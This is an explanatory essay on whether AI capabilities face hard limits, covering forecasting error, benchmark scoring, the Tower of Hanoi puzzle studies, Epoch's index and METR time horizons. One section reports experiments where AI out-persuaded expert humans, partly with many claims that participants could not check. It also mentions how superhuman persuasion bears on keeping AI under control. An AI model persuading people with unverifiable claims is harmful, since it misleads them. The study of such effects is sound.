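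These limits also apply to people, as long as an ordinary computer could efficiently imitate how their brains work, because the proofs are about the problem itself. Doctors manage by ignoring most possibilities and making rough guesses, and an AI system can do that too. In the worst cases, more computing power helps only a little. If a program tries every combination, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more yes-or-no variables in the same time.

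### Hard cases and ordinary cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, any fast method will fail on some networks, but those may not be the networks that doctors or forecasters use. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) makes this point in defence of research on faster inference. A program can often simplify the difficult parts of a particular network before it starts calculating.

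Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem has the same limitation. If an engineer tested A on 10,000 programs and it failed only on G, its score would be 99.99%. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but they reply that Gödel's and Turing's theorems were also about worst cases and still showed what is impossible in mathematics and computing. They also suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose AI systems may encounter self-referential problems. That possibility is a reason to look for such cases, but it is not yet evidence that they are common.

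Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives an average rate of false statements instead of showing that a hard case exists, and it covers every training method. But the average is over text that a calibrated model produces on its own, while chatbot users choose their own questions. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears so often in the training text. If most users ask about famous people, they will see far fewer errors than the theorem gives for the training text as a whole. Kalai and Vempala add that some real-world complications might reduce the minimum rate.

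Experiments can measure how well systems perform on ordinary cases or show where they fail, as some models do on long puzzles. But an experiment covers only the models and questions the researchers chose, so unlike a theorem, it can't rule out a better system.

None of the theorems shows that people do better in general. Neither a person nor a model can reliably state a stranger's birthday without having learned it. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they cite research showing that it is limited and prone to error. Suppose a hospital's model is stuck at a Brier score of 0.17. To attribute that score to the limit in one of these theorems, someone would have to show that the model meets the theorem's assumptions and that the hospital's patients resemble the hard cases. To show that doctors could get past that limit, they would also have to compare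 the doctors' forecasts for those patients with the model's.

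## The view that the limit lies in the world

A hospital's forecasting model may stop improving because the patients' symptoms contain no more information about what will happen, in which case neither a better model nor a better doctor would help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a similar argument about world events in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that in many areas irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing and that computers far surpass people at chess, but they think chess is unusual because speed matters so much.

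"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Their view grew out of research on predicting social outcomes. In a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor describes how he and Narayanan found major flaws in research on predicting civil wars. Their essay gives the example of a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Such mistakes make outcomes look more predictable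 than they are. They are good evidence that people have exaggerated what AI can predict, but they don't show how close human forecasters are to the best possible forecast.

### Chance alone is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if world events are partly due to chance. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* supports this by claiming that the same state of the world can lead to different futures. It adds that observations are always incomplete and imprecise, which led the originator of the "butterfly effect" to doubt that anyone could make precise weather forecasts very far ahead.

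The argument also depends on trained people being near the limit that chance sets, and they may not be, even if elections are full of chance. Suppose the best possible forecaster, using public information, would average a Brier score of 0.12 on next year's elections. An AI system could hardly improve on the best human teams if they score 0.13, but it would have plenty of room if they score 0.18. Weather is chaotic too, yet forecasters kept getting better at predicting it for decades.

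### More information moves the limit

New information can improve the best possible score, as the quick blood test did for the feverish patients. But forecasters also make errors when using the information they already have. A speaker in a Knowledge at Wharton article divides these errors into bias and noise. Bias is systematic error, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high. An example of noise is a doctor giving a patient a 60% chance of infection in the morning and 80% after lunch, although nothing has changed.

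An AI system could therefore beat people either by using the same information with less bias and noise, which would bring it closer to the limit, or by finding more information, which would lower the minimum error. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Five minutes later, it put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. Many of those sources may have repeated one another, but a person who had read only ten of them could have missed something useful.

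This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction harder to judge. They say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If an AI system beat people only because the people were overconfident, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that it had found nothing about the world that people had missed. If it won by reading more, that would be a stronger counterexample, unless people with simple search tools could find the same facts.

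*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) criticises the usual division of error into reducible and irreducible parts. This division is hard to apply to elections, partly because nobody knows what information forecasters will be able to get in ten years.

### How much room is left

Nobody can observe the best possible score directly, but researchers can check how much forecasts improve with better methods. If much more effort brings only a small gain, forecasters may be near the limit. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film receipts. Reeves thinks these small margins may mean there is little left to find.

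Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026). He points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even, so even very useful information barely changes the odds. In the American football data, the market's improvement over the simple model was half as large as the improvement from knowing the two teams' records. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection. When they looked only at games between a winning team and a losing team, the best market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the simple model.

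World events may leave more room for skill. Alexander calculates that good sports forecasts improve on a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04 on the Brier score. On Metaculus, a forecasting website with mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters improve on it by about 0.13. This suggests that Reeves's figures don't carry over directly to geopolitics. However, the 0.13 measures only the skill forecasters already have, and they could already be at the limit.

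The lecture *Limits to prediction* describes a contest that gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected by the time a child was nine. The researchers saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. If the best of many methods in such a contest barely beats a simple formula, the data probably contain little more useful information, although all the entrants may have missed the same thing.

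Another method compares forecasts made at different times before an event. Suppose the best forecasters can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't six months ahead as well as ordinary forecasters can two months ahead. The ordinary forecasters have four more months of news and do no better, so they must be short of the limit, though the best forecasters might still be at it.

Alexander also makes rough guesses by analogy. He uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He then estimates what AI would score if its advantage over the best people matched some earlier advance. To show what each score would mean, he imagines an event that a market gives a 50% chance, and estimates the average probability the AI would give it if it was in fact going to happen.

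| Assumed size of AI's advantage | AI's highest score | Average forecast when the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from a simple model to a prediction market | 56 | 54% |
| The gain from professional forecasters to Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The gap between top human chess and the best possible play, put at three pawns | 85 | 62% |

Moving from 50% to 54% can reflect forecasts that many people would pay for, because the figure is an average over good and bad calls. A calibrated forecaster who said 64% for half of such questions and 36% for the other half would also average 54% on the outcomes that occurred.

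Each row of the table is based on an assumption about how large AI's advantage will be, so the table doesn't show where the limit is. Alexander also says that some of the scores come from rough calculations he made with help from AI. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

### Testing the claim about persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more direct. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Partners were assigned at random, and participants were not told which kind they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each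 effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

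The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

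These results are evidence against the idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least by text. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that human slowness seldom matters outside tasks like chess. But Narayanan and Kapoor do allow for people's "limited patience" and for simple tools. The experiments banned copying and pasting, and a debater who could paste from a file of prepared answers might have narrowed the gap.

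The changes in opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured donations because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

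Giving away part of £1 is a weak test of acting against one's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier study in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Someone who gives 50 pence to help children may be doing what they want. A closer test would ask people to do something they would clearly regret, such as sending their savings to a fraudster, but no ethics committee would approve it. Researchers could raise the stakes within limits, for example by trying to talk people out of a £100 payment that would not go to charity. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes both predictions as already false or soon to be. The experiments support that verdict on persuasion only if one ignores the prediction's condition about self-interest.

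"Irreducible error" also describes a persuader's limits poorly. Persuasion can fail because the listener would refuse every argument, or because the persuader didn't find one that would have worked. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a computational problem. If finding the right argument is the hard part, a faster machine could have an advantage over people even if its listeners are no easier to persuade.

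### Forecasting as the test case

Alexander usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he says he has never found a decisive refutation of their forecasting prediction, and he proposes using it as a test. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he thinks there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. If AI keeps improving far beyond that level, he expects the same in other skills. In July 2026, he judged the best systems and the best people too close to separate, and he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

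A clear win for AI would be easier to interpret than a plateau. If AI scored far better than the best human teams on the same questions with the same tools, people could not have been near the limit. A plateau at the human level could mean that both had reached the limit, but it could also result from training AI on human writing.

People could dispute what a small win showed, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large an advantage must be to be "meaningful." Agreeing in advance on a figure and on the questions would help. Alexander trusts AI forecasters on elections and wars in the coming year, but he is less sure about strange events or changes over decades. A limit on predicting next year's elections might be weak evidence of a limit on predicting those.

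Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis does not depend on the result of this test. In a May 2026 post, they explain that their claim about jobs rests on how slowly organisations adopt technology, and their claim about misuse rests on whether new capabilities help attackers more than defenders. Their optimism about keeping control of advanced AI depends more on the result. In the original essay, they wrote that control would be much easier if AI were not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

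## The view that ability rises by degrees

Another view is that AI systems improve gradually, as developers train larger models on more data with better methods. Its supporters can accept that chance limits how well anyone predicts an election, but they doubt that today's models are close to that limit. They have to explain why test scores sometimes jump or drop to zero, and they do so largely by pointing to how researchers mark the tests.

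### Leaps in the scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the trend in smaller models' performance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these leaps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a model adds two numbers whose sum has five digits, and it gets a point only if all five are right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get about 3% of the answers right. At 80% per digit it will get 33% right, and at 95% it will get 77%. The model's arithmetic has improved steadily, but its score appears to jump. A short test exaggerates the effect, because with only 20 questions, the model that gets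 50% of digits right would score zero slightly more than half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition problems. When they marked whole answers, the larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly. When they instead counted how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) were wrong in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. A test with more problems showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, both of which gave full credit or none.

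However, some leaps in ability still appear when answers are scored differently. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their scores on 12 sets of questions with their "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option. This probability can rise by tiny amounts, but it too began to improve only at that loss.

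The Brier score did improve before that point, but the models may not have learned any answers. Du and colleagues used a version that adds up the squared gaps for all the options. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it 100% will average 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% will score 0.75. The second model scores better only because it is less overconfident.

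*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers another explanation for some leaps. Two models with the same design and data can end up with different abilities because their training started from different random numbers. In the paper's experiments, mostly on small models, the chance of learning a skill changed smoothly with size even though a single series of models seemed to jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some of the reported leaps but not all.

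Whichever explanation is right in a particular case, a flat line of low scores is poor evidence of a ceiling, because the models may have been improving without the scores showing it, or may have been about to improve. But if some abilities do appear suddenly, supporters of the gradual view can't rely on a smooth trend to predict when they will appear.

### How small errors add up

Similar arithmetic can make failure on a long task look like a hard limit on ability. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023.

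Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the solution. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so the model's chance of solving it is p^1,023. If the model gets 99.9% of moves right, it will solve the puzzle about 36% of the time. At 99.99%, it will solve it about 90% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
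|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

The gain per move from the second model to the third was less than a tenth of a percentage point, but someone who tested them only on the ten-disk puzzle might think the third had overcome a barrier. Testing the second model alone might also give the impression that it had hit a barrier at twelve disks.

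The formula also gives the length of task, H, that a model can complete with a success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 moves without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy it has the same chance of completing 693 moves, and at 99.99%, 6,931. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the manageable task about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that slow-looking progress on short tasks can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can handle. Researchers who measure a model's "time horizon" track such growth by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The paper also reports that real models do not follow this pattern exactly, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their mistakes.

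### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence for a wall comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They wanted puzzles whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules, so they used four:

- the Tower of Hanoi
- Checker Jumping, in which the player swaps red and blue checkers along a line
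- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks

Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a program checked every move. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For two of them, the researchers also tested a matching version that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. On easy puzzles, these ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On harder puzzles the reasoning versions did better, and on the hardest both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

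As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote more working, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most had plenty of their allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues also gave models a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers.

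### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that most of the collapse came from the design of the experiment. (He credited Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing.) Some of the River Crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, had no solution, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve them.

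Lawsen also argued that models were reaching their output limits or cutting their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model began a Tower of Hanoi solution and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but says he could not afford enough trials for a firm statistical result.

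Shojaee and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper by dropping the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but removing them leaves most of the River Crossing result intact.

The argument about room is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a model with 64,000 tokens has enough room to list the moves for 12 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. He acknowledges this and suggests that they stopped because they misjudged how much room they had. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models usually made a wrong move early on, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks. Stopping early can't explain errors made before the models stopped. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models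 in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a separate Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer hit the output limit, and likewise concludes that the limit was not the main cause.

Lawsen's program test shows only that the models know the standard method. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and compare using one to a student having software do a calculus exam. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn what a model can do by itself. But a model that can write and run the program can easily solve the twelve-disk puzzle for someone who needs the solution.

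### What the arithmetic explains

Accumulated small errors account for part of Apple's result. If the model's first error in an eight-disk puzzle typically comes around move 50, it makes an error on about 2% of its moves. At that rate, it would complete all 255 moves correctly about 0.6% of the time, so it would most likely fail all 25 attempts and score zero.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers kept the number of disks at ten and varied how many opening moves the model had to list. They also labelled the disks in a random order so that the model could not repeat a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the list got longer, and the decline fitted a mathematical model in which random errors accumulate.

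Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation, that language models collapse because they normally choose each token partly at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off. It still collapsed, and in the Tower of Hanoi it collapsed one disk earlier, so random choice was not the main cause. Errors could still have accumulated, because the token with the highest probability can also be wrong.

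A model may also fail to benefit from a procedure for unsurprising reasons. If it already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but makes mistakes while carrying out the moves, giving it the method again will not prevent those mistakes. The procedure for Checker Jumping was to try possible moves and go back when they failed, so the model still had to search for the solution.

Other findings don't fit the simple formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If it had made errors on 2% of its moves there too, it would have succeeded only about 53% of the time. It must have been much more accurate per move with five disks than with eight. Adding disks increases the number of moves and also makes each move harder to get right, perhaps because the model has more to keep track of.

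River Crossing is a clearer exception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong as early as the fourth move of the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves, even though it could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Length is therefore probably not the only problem. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the models relied more on familiar solutions than on the rules, which is close to what Felin and Holweg would expect, and different training might remove the limit.

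The formula also does not explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish. If so, they had some useful information about their own limits, but a wrong list of moves does not give the user that information.

The problem persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the experiment to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It also describes a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, which it attributes to errors that compound as each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Those two models came out in late 2025, however, and developers have since released stronger ones. To distinguish a fixed limit from gradual improvement, researchers would need to run the same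 puzzles on each new generation and see whether the collapse keeps shifting to harder puzzles.

### An index of general ability

Puzzles like these test only a small part of what people want from AI. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many kinds of test in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* explains that the index draws on over three dozen benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and uses at least four scores for each model. A single benchmark stops being informative once all the best models get nearly everything right. By combining easier and harder benchmarks, Epoch can compare models from different years, even if they did not all take the same tests. This is a little like comparing two students who sat different exams by looking at other students who sat both.

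Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line, at 14 points per year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate was 6 points per year before then and for non-reasoning models. Thirteen models set new records during the faster rise, from o1-mini at 137 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.

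This is the best evidence for gradual improvement. Apple published its puzzle results in June 2025, when the record was about 148, and the index shows no sign of levelling off there. The models that collapsed may have had a real weakness, but their successors still improved on tests in general.

The points are hard to interpret. A rise of 14 points does not mean that a model makes 14% fewer errors, and a steady rise in points need not mean steady improvement in anything that matters to a user. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the index, describes a typical year's progress as about as large as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

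### Averages and forecasts

An average can rise even if one of the skills it measures does not improve. If nine of ten skills each improve by 10 points and the tenth stays the same, the average still rises by 9 points. A hospital that cared mainly about the tenth skill would learn little from the average. Benchmarks also need some way of marking answers, so the average may leave out judgement altogether.

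*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on LessWrong, splits the index into four kinds of ability and compares models with people. It estimates that models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but cautions that this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On "fluid intelligence", models have probably passed the average person but not human experts. If progress continues in a straight line, they will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028. Four of the ten runs of the analysis gave a different solution, which would move these dates by months or years.

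Those dates also depend on the trend continuing, and Epoch calls its own projection of the trend "naive". Its record shows how unreliable that assumption can be. Extending the trend for models that don't write out long working would have given a best score of about 144 in June 2026. The actual best was 162, because a new method made progress faster than expected. The same kind of forecast could be too high if developers run short of data or money, or if the current method yields smaller gains.

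Steady progress in ability would also be harder to see on uncertain questions than on long tasks marked all-or-nothing. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that halved its error rate per move from 0.1% to 0.05% would raise its success rate on ten disks from 36% to 60%. All-or-nothing marking makes this small gain look like a breakthrough. But a forecaster who gives a 60% chance to events whose true chance is 70%, and then halves this error by saying 65%, would lower the expected Brier score only from 0.22 to 0.2125, where the best possible score is 0.21. Chance can hide such a small improvement, and researchers would need a great many questions to tell it from a plateau.

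## The view that each model has a profile of abilities

Both an average score and a broad term like "reasoning" can hide a model's weak skills. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, gets nearly full marks on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It scores 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the harder part. A researcher could use the GSM8K result to argue that the model can reason, or the harder OlymMATH result to argue that it can't.

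Supporters of the fifth view think that the question "can it reason?" has no answer until someone specifies how difficult the task is. They also think that a model can be good at one skill and poor at another, as a decathlete may be good at the high jump and poor at the javelin. If so, AI could stop improving at one skill while it continues to improve at another.

### Rating what a question demands

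Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. They rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to "5+". Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of different subjects. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, because a model may fail a long or unfamiliar question even if no single step is hard.

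The levels are meant to rise by powers of ten. A question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would be about 95% likely to include someone who gets it right, and at level 4 if that would take a group of 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and discussed their ratings until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

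### Drawing the curve

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models, from early ones that answered 10% correctly to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84%. For each model and each ability, they plotted the share of correct answers at each level of demand.

Most questions demand several things at once, so a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. To reduce this problem, the researchers used a question to measure an ability only if none of its other demands was rated higher than the demand for that ability. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions. They fitted an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results and defined a model's ability as roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, that level was 4.3. It gets some questions at level 5 right and some at level 3 wrong.

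An ability score is supposed to be more stable than a test score. Llama got 62% of those science questions right. If an examiner added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, Llama's test score would fall below 40%, but the curve would not change, because the model would still get the same share right at each level of difficulty.

The 18 scores make up a model's profile. In the study, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to write out their reasoning did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result on understanding other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

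### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Suppose a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires a 4 on the second ability and the model has only a 2. If the profile is right, we can predict and explain this failure without running the model.

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on each model's past results. The program estimated the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 18 ratings and how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong (this measure is called AUROC). Guessing would score 50%. On average, the programs scored 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81%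 on new kinds of task and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also scored 84% on familiar tasks, but only 69% on new benchmarks.

The program was also well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Like Doctor A, a program that gave every question the same probability could be calibrated on familiar tasks, but its AUROC would be only 50%.

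*ADeLe*, Microsoft's account of the study it was involved in, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1.

A better test of the fifth view is whether 18 ratings predict better than one does. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. That single rating scored 73% on familiar tasks, compared with 84% for the full set. On new benchmarks, the gap shrank to about five points. The extra ratings therefore add useful information, but a single difficulty rating already predicts fairly well.

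The trained program also doesn't use a model's ability scores. When the researchers instead used a formula that compares each ability with each demand, the best version scored 76%, only slightly better than the single difficulty rating. The 18 scores are therefore more convincing as a description of a model than as a tool for predicting what it will do.

### Chance in the data

No predictor could reach 100% on these questions, because a model's answers are partly due to luck. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 70% right. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Two wordings of a question may get different answers even though they have the same ratings. The program that marks the answers also makes mistakes.

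Zhou and colleagues class all of this as irreducible uncertainty, along with the possibility that a model has memorised an answer. But some of this uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Someone who could search the training data might find out whether a question was in it, and better marking would remove some of the errors. The researchers expect predictions to improve as AI gets better at marking answers and rating questions. A prediction score of 84% therefore does not measure how much of a model's behaviour is due to chance.

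The benchmark questions also have answer keys, so this luck concerns only whether the model will find the answer, unlike the chance in an election or an illness. One of the 18 scales rates how much a question demands recognising what one doesn't know, and it was the most useful rating for predicting success overall. But a model's high score on that scale doesn't guarantee that its stated probabilities are calibrated.

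### Can AI reason?

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the study by Zhou and colleagues as resolving a long-running debate about whether AI can reason. On this account, researchers reached opposite conclusions because their tests made different demands. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rated a dozen well-known tests of "reasoning".

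| Test | Common conclusion | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary maths) | AI can reason | Reasoning around level 1 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | AI can reason | Reasoning at levels 2–3 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | AI can reason | Reasoning around level 3, with higher demands on knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | AI can't reason | Reasoning at levels 4–5 |

The OlymMATH results fit the explanation well. The easier problems mostly require reasoning at about level 3, and more of the harder ones are at level 4. The small DeepSeek model's ability is near these levels, where its curve is steepest, so a modest increase in difficulty causes a large drop in its score. A much weaker or much stronger model might lose fewer than 10 percentage points between the same two sets.

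The explanation works less well for *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple's study of puzzles. Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' collapse on those puzzles mainly to length, but models failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Differences in difficulty can explain why a model passes one test and fails another. They can't settle whether passing such tests amounts to reasoning at all, which Felin and Holweg doubt, or whether later models will pass the tests that current ones fail. Microsoft's summary is that AI systems can reason "but only up to a point", which could be true whether that point is fixed or moves with later models.

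### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks one such point over time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it achieves a given success rate. This is close to an ability score on one of Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales, the one based on how long a task takes a competent person.

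On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success it was only 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to work out the whole curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

p/(1 − p) = (289/t)^b.

The left side is the odds of success, which are 1 (even) when t is 289 minutes. At 27 minutes they are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585. Doubling the length of a task therefore cuts the odds of success by a third. Solving for t then extends the curve to higher success rates.

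| Chance of success | Length of task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR |
| 80% | 27 min | METR |
| 90% | about 7 min | calculated from the curve |
| 95% | about 2 min | calculated from the curve |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | calculated from the curve |

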